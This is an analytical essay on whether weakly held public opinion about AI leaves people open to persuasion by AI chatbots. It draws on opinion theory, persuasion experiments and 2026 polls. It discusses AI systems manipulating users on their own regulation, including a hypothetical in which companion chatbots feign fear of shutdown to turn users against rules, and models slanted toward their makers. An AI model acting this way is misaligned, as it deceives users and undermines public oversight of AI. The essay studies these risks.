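# Weakly held public opinion on AI and its vulnerability to persuasion by AI systems

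## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Pollsters have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. They ask whether governments should regulate it, whether it will destroy jobs and whether it might one day endanger humanity, and most people give some answer. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed these surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. They described many people's views as mixed or even inconsistent, and reported that small differences in terminology produced very different responses. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds.

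Many people have started to look things up by asking AI systems. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can write and converse, and companies offer them to the public as chatbots. These companies have a great deal of money at stake in how governments treat AI. This raises the worry that AI systems could shift public opinion on their own regulation, and through it the law. The worry rests on four claims: most people hold their opinions on AI loosely, loosely held opinions are easy to change, AI systems are good at changing opinions, and the companies that build them gain or lose depending on what the public thinks of AI.

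The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described this idea before ChatGPT existed, in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. In one pessimistic scenario, companies use the companion chatbots already in people's homes to fight unwelcome regulation. The chatbots present themselves as afraid of being modified or shut down, and their users come to sympathise with them and oppose the rules. Barnes offered this as a scenario, not as a forecast, and warned that people tend to exaggerate worries about persuasion.

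To test the claim, it helps to take it apart into five links:

1. People hold their opinions on AI weakly.
2. Weakly held opinions move further than firm ones.
3. AI systems persuade well.
4. Someone with a stake in AI policy is in a position to steer what these systems tell people, or a model favours its maker without anyone having arranged it.
5. The movement lasts, and it affects votes or policy.

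Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the effect on the claim depends on which one is false. If weak opinions move no further than firm ones, AI systems might still change what people think about AI, but only as much as they change what people think about anything else. If the change fades within a week or never affects how people vote, persuasion has altered little more than survey answers.

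The link about interests covers both a slant that a company gives its model on purpose and one that training might introduce by accident. A user would see the same answers either way. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) describes the incentive for a deliberate slant: AI companies exist to make a profit, their leaders care about the company's political as well as financial success, and a model that avoids damaging talk about its maker helps with both. Human commentators are biased too, but their biases vary from person to person, whereas every running copy of a model has the same bias.

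Some developers have publicly promised to avoid this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic writes in its equivalent document for Claude that it does not want the model to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". Finke and Casper looked for statements from Google and Alibaba on manipulation or conflicts of interest in their models and found none. Such promises are evidence of what a company wants people to expect, but finding out how the model behaves takes an audit.

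### Direction, salience and strength

Ruth is an invented survey respondent. In March a pollster asks her whether the government should regulate AI, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and she picks 70. She then ranks ten issues by importance and puts AI last. In April the pollster asks the first question again, and she picks 45.

Direction is the side Ruth takes, which was in favour of regulation in March and slightly against it in April. Salience is how important the issue is to her compared with other issues, and for her it is at the bottom of the list. Attitude strength is how lasting her view is and how well it resists change. A drop of 25 points in a month suggests a weak attitude but doesn't prove it, since she may have read something in between that gave her a good reason to reconsider.

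Polls mostly report direction, which is a poor guide to strength or salience. Two people can both pick 70 but differ in how firmly they hold that view, which is why *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* separates strength from valence, the psychologists' word for direction. An alarming opinion can also have low salience, as in the title of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. An opinion can even be strong without being salient. A man may rank daylight saving time last among ten issues and still refuse to change his mind about it for forty years, so a pollster could not conclude from Ruth's ranking alone that her view is weak.

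Psychologists usually define a strong attitude as one that lasts and has effects, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* divides each of these in two. An attitude can last by staying stable when nobody challenges it or by resisting attempts to change it. It can affect what a person does or how she takes in new information. Ruth's two answers bear only on whether her view is stable when unchallenged. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for separate outcomes with different causes. If they are right, a poll in which people change their answers does not show that an argument would persuade them, or that their views have no influence on their vote.

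If "weak" means "easy to change", the claim that weak opinions move further is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Researchers therefore have to measure strength in some other way before they try to persuade anyone, for instance by asking people how certain they are, how much the issue matters to them personally, or what they think on two occasions some weeks apart. According to the review *Attitude Strength* (2023), scholars long assumed that virtually every persuasion technique would work better on weak attitudes, but more recent research suggests that some techniques may work better on strong ones.

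Low salience may make opinions on AI easier to change, but it also limits their political effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems the public considers important, and connects that rank to how much weight the issue carries in government policy. Ruth may be easy to persuade about AI because she gives it so little thought. For the same reason, she is unlikely to base her vote on it, so a politician has little to fear from her whichever side she ends up on.

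### How a persuasion experiment works

If Ruth had spent ten minutes with a chatbot between her two answers, an onlooker might credit it with changing her opinion by 25 points, even though her answer would have shifted anyway. People with weakly held opinions often change their answers like this without being persuaded.

Experimenters deal with it by recruiting many people and letting chance decide who meets the persuader. Everyone first states an opinion. One group, the treatment group, then talks with an AI system that has instructions to argue for a particular position, while the other, the control group, does something else. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again. Because chance formed the groups, they start out alike on average in age, politics and firmness of opinion, and the ordinary wandering of answers affects both. The difference left over is the persuasive effect:

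effect = (treatment after − treatment before) − (control after − control before)

If the treatment group's average rises from 52 to 60 while the control group's rises from 52 to 53, the effect is 7 points. Since the groups began alike, researchers can also compare their final answers and use the earlier ones to make the estimate more precise. The earlier answers also let researchers sort people by how firm their opinions were at the start and see whose opinions changed.

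The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group chat with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic, so their result measures the full effect of a persuasive conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their result measures only what the conversation added to the cards. A small effect in that study would be compatible with a large total influence.

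The choice of outcome matters as much. A question about support for a petition measures an attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues asked such questions but also measured behavior by inviting people to sign a real petition on a separate website. Signing required a name and email address, and they counted only people who finished. To measure lasting change, experimenters have to question the same people again weeks later. Nearly all participants are also paid to sit through the conversation, whereas a real campaign would have to get their attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers getting attention the harder part of the job.

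### Reading the units

Results come in three units. The first, points on a 0–100 scale, measures how far the average answer moved. An average shift of 5 points can mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest stayed where they were.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 54% of the control group and 59% of the treatment group favour a law, the effect is 5 percentage points. Percentage points also suit acts that a person either does or does not do, such as signing a petition.

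The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers can divide a shift in opinion by the standard deviation to compare a result from a seven-point scale with one from a 0–100 scale.

These units have no fixed conversion rate. The table below shows three hypothetical populations whose opinions on regulating AI follow a bell curve. In each, every person moves 5 points towards regulation, and anyone above 50 counts as in favour.

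| Invented public | Average before | Standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Share in favour, before and after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided, views widely spread | 50 | 25 | 0.20 | 50% → 58% | 8 |
| Evenly divided, views bunched in the middle | 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% → 69% | 19 |
| Already favourable | 70 | 15 | 0.33 | 91% → 95% | 4 |

People may cluster around the midpoint of an opinion scale on a subject they have barely considered. When they do, a shift of 5 points on that scale turns an even split into a 69% majority. A newspaper would report a swing of 19 percentage points, even though nobody had changed their mind by much.

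### Persuasion and manipulation

A 5-point shift in opinion is the same measurement whether a sound argument or a trick produced it. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises awareness. It describes manipulators as influencing people who do not fully know or understand what is happening, and rational persuaders as arguing honestly, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and "manipulation" for the harmful part of it, which gets around a person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They consider the process of manipulation always harmful, even if it fails, and its outcome harmful only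 if the person changes in a way that is against their interests.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The entry also notes a problem with the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss.

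The hard case for chatbots is an answer that is true but partial. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether a proposed AI law is a good idea, and it lists four accurate drawbacks and no benefits. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls the human version of this "rational manipulation". A persuader does it when she sincerely believes her conclusion, knows of a true fact that her listener might count against it, and deliberately withholds that fact for fear it will mislead him, while he has no compelling reason to expect this of her. The last condition matters for AI because Ruth knows to discount what a lobbyist tells her, but has less reason to discount a product whose maker describes it as neutral.

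The rest of the definition is harder to apply to a model, because it depends on sincere belief and deliberate choice. It is also narrower than some of the companies' rules. Breakey does not count leading with one's best arguments as rational manipulation, particularly when time is short, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec lists "selective emphasis" as one form that forbidden steering can take.

Experiments seldom separate rational persuasion from manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, observes that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative tactics, and that often no clear line divides the two. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because either kind of tactic may have produced the change.

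Being open to change is not in itself a defect. Breakey treats the capacity to respond to reasons as part of what we respect in other people when we argue with them instead of tricking them. If Ruth went from 70 to 45 because she learned that the proposed law would do nothing about the harms that worried her, she reasoned well. On a new and technical subject that she has hardly looked into, a loosely held opinion is probably the right kind to have. The danger is that she hears only one side, from a speaker whose interest she cannot see. An experiment that finds large shifts in opinion on AI therefore cannot show whether people are vulnerable or merely willing to learn unless it also examines what moved them and where they end up after hearing the other side.

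## Theories of how opinions form and harden

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart, and asked them the same questions about government policy. The political scientist Philip Converse reported the results in a 1964 essay that researchers still debate. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

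People can change their minds for good reasons over two years, so Converse looked at the pattern of the changes. Respondents' answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers as well as their answers from 1958 did. If people had been moving gradually from one view to another, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse inferred that the public consisted of a "hard core" with settled opinions and a remainder whose answers varied at random. This description almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions slightly less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

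These figures suggest that only about three people in ten had an opinion of their own on a typical question. If a share s of the public always gives the same answer and everyone else tosses a coin, the proportion who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 13/20 when s = 0.3. Converse later called the other people's answers non-attitudes, because those people had no opinion until an interviewer asked for one.

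Converse thought that most people care about some issues and not others. Someone might follow racial policy, for example, but ignore foreign aid. He called the people with real opinions on a given subject its "issue public", and argued that a controversy has political effects, such as letters to newspapers and changed votes, only among them. None of the eight issue publics he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, for the question about government and private business, included less than 20%. That question was abstract and did not indicate who would gain from either answer. A question about whether the government should regulate AI companies has much the same form.

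Answers were steadier when a policy plainly affected a visible group of people, and party loyalty was far steadier than any opinion on policy. People can also form opinions on an issue quickly if someone links it in a simple way to something they already care about. In 1960 almost the whole electorate learned that the Democratic candidate for president was Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. If Converse is right, most people's views on AI could stay random for years and then settle within months once a party or candidate provides such a link.

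### Noise in the question or in the person

Ruth, the invented respondent who went from 70 to 45 on regulating AI, might have had the same opinion all along. "Regulate" is a vague word, and she may have pictured safety tests in March and a ban on chatbots in April. Achen (1975) made this argument about Converse's data in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. When he estimated and corrected for the random error that vague questions had introduced, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Steady opinions combined with random error also explain why people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did.

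Converse had answered Achen's objection about question wording before Achen raised it. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. If the wording confused people, it mostly confused those who had shown no interest in the issue. Converse had also estimated that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would repeat their positions after two years, but Achen pointed out that the researchers had to reword the questions for Congress, which weakens the comparison with the public.

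Later researchers tried to remove the error by averaging people's answers to several questions on one subject. Random errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average should be steadier than any single answer. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and concluded that most people do have stable opinions, at least on broad subjects such as economic policy.

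But averaging cancels randomness from every source, including a person's own indecision. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, tried to separate the sources by checking whether people knew which side each party or candidate took on an issue. Using an American survey that interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions and compared the scores from the two years. Among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between the scores was 0.88, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Among those who got all four wrong, it was 0.36, even after averaging. General knowledge of politics made much less difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67.

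Freeder and colleagues concluded that the instability lies mainly in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Those people knew the parties' positions and agreed with their own party. The study does not show whether people adopt their party's position or learn the parties' positions because they already care about the issue. Either way, party positions do little to stabilize opinions on an issue where the parties have not taken clear and opposite sides.

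A third explanation is that people's answers are partly random. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes. Rewriting four questions from a major election survey to meet modern standards made no significant difference. In another test, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for a vote in each of four races. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but 45% of people did not. Jenke and King attribute a large part of survey instability to this natural variability, which even a perfect questionnaire would not remove. Their questions usually asked people to choose between invented options, such as two made-up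 candidates, so the result applies less directly to policies that people have heard debated for years.

The dispute matters for persuasion because different kinds of publics can change their survey answers at the same rate. Suppose people are asked the same yes-or-no question twice, and 46% toss a coin each time while the rest always give the same answer. Half of the coin-tossers will change their answer, which is 23% of the public. Now suppose everyone has a preference and expresses it 87% of the time. The share who change is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, which is also about 23%. Nearly half of the first public has no opinion to defend, while everyone in the second has one. Unstable answers on AI are therefore only weak evidence that an argument would move people.

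### Reception and acceptance

The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people usually hold a loose collection of reasons for and against a position, rather than a finished opinion, and form an answer when asked. His 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* set this out as the receive-accept-sample model. Its basic unit is the "consideration", which the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* defines as any reason that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other.

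A message can influence a person only if they receive it and take it in. People who follow politics closely take in far more messages than others. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their values or their party if they know enough to notice the conflict, so politically aware people are better at resisting them. A message that a person accepts becomes one of the considerations they can draw on later. When a pollster asks a question, the person draws on the considerations that come to mind most easily, often recent ones, and answers according to the balance among them. If seven of Ruth's ten considerations favour regulation and all are equally easy to recall, she has a 70% chance of answering in favour.

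Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people's answers are unstable because they hold conflicting considerations and sample a different few each time. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, describes real attitude change as a lasting shift in the balance of these considerations, and so in the long-run chance of each answer, rather than as a conversion. A question can change an answer by briefly bringing new considerations to mind, without changing that underlying balance. If researchers question someone straight after a conversation, its arguments are still fresh in the person's mind, so the researchers cannot tell how much of any change in the answers will last.

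For a message to change someone's mind, the person has to receive it and accept it:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)

Awareness raises the first factor and, for messages that go against a person's leanings, lowers the second. Most of the model's surprising predictions come from these two effects. The table below uses invented numbers for a message that goes against the leanings of everyone in it.

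| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of change in ordinary life | Chance of change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In ordinary life, moderately aware people are the most likely to change their opinions. The least aware would accept a message more readily, but most of them never come across it. An experiment that assigns people to a conversation with a chatbot ensures that nearly everyone receives the message. The least aware then appear the most persuadable, six times as likely to change as the most aware, because the experiment pays them to listen to a message most would otherwise miss. Field studies are needed to determine how far these results apply to people who choose what to read.

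Reception also depends on the message. Zaller (1992), in *Tests of the one-message model*, treats the message's intensity and the familiarity of the issue as further influences on who changes their opinion. A presidential campaign is intense enough to reach people who normally ignore politics. If it raised reception in the low group from 0.2 to 0.8, their chance of change would rise from 0.12 to 0.48, making them the group most likely to change, without any experiment. A chatbot that brought up AI policy with all of its users might have a similar effect.

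Zaller's theory has had mixed success. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested it in *The RAS Model* on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The issue was new and technical, but the campaign was intense. Their survey covered 3,609 people, with about 80 different people interviewed on each of its 47 days. As the theory predicts, more aware people were more likely to know where the parties stood (65% of the most aware third knew, against 30% of the least aware third). They then looked only at people who had received the messages, which is the closest one can get to setting reception to 1 in a real election.

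Contrary to the theory, the most aware of these people did not do the most to bring their opinions into line with their values. Among voters who leaned against the agreement, the estimated chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points at the lowest level of awareness and by 55 at the highest. Dobrzynska and Blais concluded that awareness mattered little, and observed that researchers can too easily rescue the theory by deciding afterwards that a campaign was more or less intense than it had seemed. One election cannot settle the question, and these voters were moving towards their own leanings, whereas the table above concerns messages that go against people's leanings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who know little about politics will move much further than others once a message reaches them.

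### Weighing new evidence against old

Awareness and strength of opinion are different things. A retired engineer may ignore politics altogether and still have firm views about AI. A simple model from probability theory describes strength directly. It treats a belief as a position with a weight behind it, where the weight stands for how much evidence the person feels she already has. A Bayesian reasoner, meaning someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, then takes a weighted average:

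new belief = (old weight × old belief + message weight × message position) ÷ (old weight + message weight)

The belief's new weight is the sum of its old weight and the weight of the new evidence. Suppose that Ana and Ben both score 50 on regulating AI. Ana has barely thought about it, so her belief has a weight of 4. Ben has followed the subject for years, so his has a weight of 36. Each has a conversation with a weight of 4, in which the arguments point to a score of 80. Ana moves to (4 × 50 + 4 × 80) ÷ 8 = 65 and Ben to (36 × 50 + 4 × 80) ÷ 40 = 53, so the conversation moves Ana five times as far as Ben.

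| What they have heard | Ana (weak belief) | Ben (firm belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 |
| One conversation in favour | 65 | 53 |
| One in favour, then one against | 50 | 50 |
| Nine in favour | 77 | 65 |
| Nine in favour, then one against | 72 | 63 |

An opposing conversation of equal weight, pointing to 20, moves both of them back to 50. Ana's weak belief is as easy to move back as it was to move at first, so a large effect in an experiment with one conversation is little evidence of where she will end up if she later hears a counterargument.

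If Ana instead hears only one side, nine conversations in favour of regulation bring her score to 77 and the weight of her belief to 40, slightly more than Ben started with. A conversation against regulation would now lower her score by only about 5 points, compared with 15 at the beginning. Whoever reaches people first and keeps the other side out can therefore turn a weak opinion into a firm one of their choosing. This is the more serious worry about chatbots, since a person may use the same one every day for years.

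The calculation assumes that each conversation brings new evidence. Nine repetitions of one argument should count for little more than one. Every copy of a model also has the same bias, so nine conversations with it are less independent than nine conversations with different people. A user who overlooks this will become more confident than she should be. The weight of a message also depends on how much the listener trusts its source. If Ana thought the speaker had something to gain and gave the first conversation a weight of 1, she would move to 56 rather than 65.

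The model also predicts that people who have already heard an argument will move less when an experimenter presents it again. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call this earlier exposure pretreatment and criticise researchers for ignoring it. Someone who has heard years of debate on gun control has probably heard most of the arguments a persuader could offer. If opinions on AI shift further than opinions on guns, this may be because people are hearing the arguments for the first time. The gap would then close as the public debate went on, even if AI systems remained just as persuasive.

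### What hardens an opinion

Kinder argued in *Belief systems today* (2006) that researchers should study attitudes held with conviction at least as much as non-attitudes. Psychologists have studied such attitudes under the name of attitude strength. Jon Krosnick found in the 1980s that people who considered a policy issue personally important had more stable opinions on it. People tend to look for information about things that matter to them, think about what they find, and see how it fits with their other views, each of which gives an opinion more support.

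Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in their elaboration likelihood model that people who are motivated and able to think about a message judge its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's expertise. In an experiment published in 1981, they and Rachel Goldman told some students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam the next year, and told others that it might do so in ten years. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the rest responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

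According to this model, an attitude based on careful thought lasts longer, resists attack better and affects behaviour more than one based on a mental shortcut. Low interest in AI therefore both helps and hinders a persuader. People who don't care may accept a claim because the chatbot sounds knowledgeable, but the change in their opinion should fade. If the conversation interests them enough to think the arguments through, they will be harder to persuade with bad arguments and more likely to keep the opinion they form.

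In politics, people can also acquire a stable opinion without much thought by taking it from leaders they trust. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports that among the best-informed quarter of American registered voters in 2008, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. A view on the war does not imply a view on the climate, and Zaller thinks that many well-informed people hold both opinions because their party does.

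In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same voters to test whether people choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already support. When an issue becomes prominent in a campaign, voters' opinions on it often line up more closely with their choice of candidate. Lenz checked whether the opinions people held before the issue became prominent predicted later changes in whom they supported, and found that mostly they did not. In the 2000 US election, for instance, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the view of the one they already preferred.

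Cues from leaders can give an opinion the stability that Freeder and colleagues found, but they may not give it political force. Zaller accepts Lenz's evidence and writes that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He also thinks his own book overstated leaders' influence. Some attitudes, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism, are hard for any leader to shift, and politicians often act on what they expect the public to want even when polls do not show it. An argument about AI may be more persuasive if it appeals to one of these older attitudes than if it tries to create a new one.

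Leaders who disagree also give people opposing arguments, so Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended his model to two competing flows of messages. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested such competition in experiments by giving people different combinations of frames, which present an issue so that some considerations come to mind more readily than others. For example, limits on urban growth could be framed as protecting open space or as raising home prices. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not remove it, so a strong frame could still beat a weak one.

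In 2010 Chong and Druckman varied the time between opposing messages. The messages cancelled out when people received them together. When they came days or weeks apart, most people sided with the most recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. In the Bayesian calculation, the order of messages makes no difference and nobody forgets. Once forgetting is included, hearing both sides protects people mainly if they hear them close together, and a source that people consult daily has an advantage over one they encounter once a month.

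### Evidence that everyone moves by about the same amount

The political scientist Alexander Coppock disputes the prediction, shared by most of these theories, that some kinds of people should change their opinions much more than others. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he brought together many survey experiments that gave people information or arguments about policy. People on both sides of an issue generally moved toward the position the material supported, and by similar small amounts. Opponents and supporters stayed about as far apart as before, which is why he describes the movement as parallel.

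An earlier study by Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found the same for political advertising. They ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and about 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, the advertisements had small effects on how people felt about the candidates and how they planned to vote. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in competitive and safe states, and early and late in the campaign. If weak opinions moved much further, the effects should have been larger early on, when fewer voters had made up their minds. Enns had already proposed in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (2007) that opinion changes uniformly across the public, and tested this on attitudes to the Vietnam War and to defence spending.

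These results are strong evidence against huge shifts among the uninformed, but they do not settle the case of AI. Most of the comparisons were between groups defined by traits such as party, age or education. Two Republicans of the same age can differ greatly in how firmly they hold an opinion, so a study can find equal movement across parties and still miss a difference between firm and weak opinions within each. Presidential candidates are also among the most familiar subjects in politics. Nearly every voter had heard of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by 2016, and even early in the campaign, few who saw an advertisement could have known as little about the candidates as many people know about AI.

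### Where the theories disagree

The table shows the result each theory implies for an experiment in which researchers assign people to a persuasive conversation and later let them hear the other side. Converse and Achen were explaining survey answers rather than persuasion, so their rows are extrapolations.

| Theory | Who moves furthest in the conversation | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes (Converse) | People outside the issue public | Their answers soon become random again |
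| Error in the question (Achen) | People with unstable answers move no further than others | A real change lasts, however much single answers vary |
| Receive-accept-sample (Zaller) | The least politically aware, if the message goes against their leanings | New considerations stay in the pool but compete with later ones |
| Bayesian updating | The least certain, and those who have heard the fewest arguments | The change lasts until opposing evidence arrives |
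| Elaboration likelihood (Petty and Cacioppo) | The uninterested if the source impresses them, the interested if the arguments are good | The change lasts if people thought the arguments through |
| Parallel persuasion (Coppock) | Nobody in particular | Everyone keeps some of a small change |

Researchers can test Converse against Achen by interviewing people twice before they talk to the AI and comparing those who changed their answer with those who did not. To test Zaller, they need a quiz about politics, and to test the Bayesian account, they need to ask people how certain they are. These measures identify different people as having weak opinions, so a study that finds politically ignorant people are no easier to persuade than others has not shown the same about uncertain people. Readers of experiments with AI persuaders therefore need to check which measure each one used.

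The theories also differ on whether opinions about AI will affect votes. If Converse is right, anyone who gets people to care about AI brings them into its issue public, the group whose opinions on the issue affect what they do. Lenz's evidence suggests that most voters who form a firm view on AI will have taken it from a candidate they already supported, and that it will hardly change whom they vote for. In that case, a company that wanted to influence the law might do better to persuade a few party leaders than millions of chatbot users.

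## What surveys show about how firmly people hold views on AI

Polls show clearly that by late 2026 most Americans took a negative view of AI and wanted rules for it. They show less about how firmly people hold these views, because pollsters rarely ask respondents how certain they are. The evidence on firmness is mostly indirect. Opinions may be weakly held if many people choose a middle answer or say they don't know, if results move a lot when the question changes, or if AI ranks low among the country's problems, but each of these can also happen when opinions are firm.

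### Which side people take

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of US adults that asked about AI in different ways. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be very inaccurate. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

Two polls from the autumn asked about more specific worries. One is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran the other, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

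| Poll (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good, 13% no opinion |
| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
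| AP-NORC, October | How fast AI is developing | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Support for rules is even more lopsided. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half thought the same about promoting innovation. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

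A chatbot that argued against regulation would therefore have to persuade a large majority. It would also be taking the side of AI company leaders, and 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders.

### Middle answers and missing ones

Pew Research Center has asked Americans its question about concern and excitement over AI every year since 2021. The latest results are in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and The Living Library, a site that collects research, reprinted the whole series.

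| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the movement came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The middle group shrank by 10 points and concern grew by 14, which is what crystallization would look like. Then it stopped. The middle answer has attracted between 36% and 38% of people in every survey since, although AI itself has changed enormously. (Roser notes that the 2021 question described AI in different words, so comparisons with that year are looser.)

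Some of the 37% in the middle probably have no real opinion. Others may have many reasons on both sides, as Zaller's model would suggest, and some will have thought the matter through. A biologist who expects AI to help design both new medicines and new weapons has good grounds for feeling equally concerned and excited, and her view might be very hard to change.

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how they felt about AI and offered both a middle answer and a "not sure" answer. Of those surveyed, 32% felt equally positive and negative, and only 9% were not sure. Most people who lean neither way, then, seem to think of themselves as having mixed views rather than no view.

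In the Annenberg survey, 23% of people who don't use AI were not sure how they felt about it, compared with 5% of heavy users. Non-users were also the most hostile group, with 35% feeling very negative about AI, compared with 16% of heavy users. The sample included only 195 non-users, so these figures are rough. They do complicate the worry that chatbots could sway people with weak views on AI, because the people most likely to be unsure about AI don't use it.

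Offering a "not sure" option can also show which answers people otherwise choose for lack of a better one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* offered one in February 2026, and 16% chose it. Another 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The three answers AP-NORC published in October add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for undecided respondents. AP-NORC's figure for "too fast" was only one point higher than Pew's, while its figures for "about right" and "too slow" were 14 points higher combined.

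The simplest explanation is that undecided people mostly say the pace is fine when they have to choose. If so, the majority who say "too fast" hold that view firmly, and the less firmly held answers are among those who say the pace is fine. The two polls were eight months apart and used different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

More people also give no answer when a question takes more thought. About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no answer on whether AI might threaten human survival. When the pollsters asked whether they worried more about people using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own, 12% offered no opinion, 52% chose people and 33% chose the agents.

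### General mood and particular measures

Small changes in a question don't swing survey results on the speed of AI, as they would if people's opinions on AI were all weakly held. Pew found 63%, AP-NORC found 64%, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May 2026, using yet another wording and a panel of volunteers.

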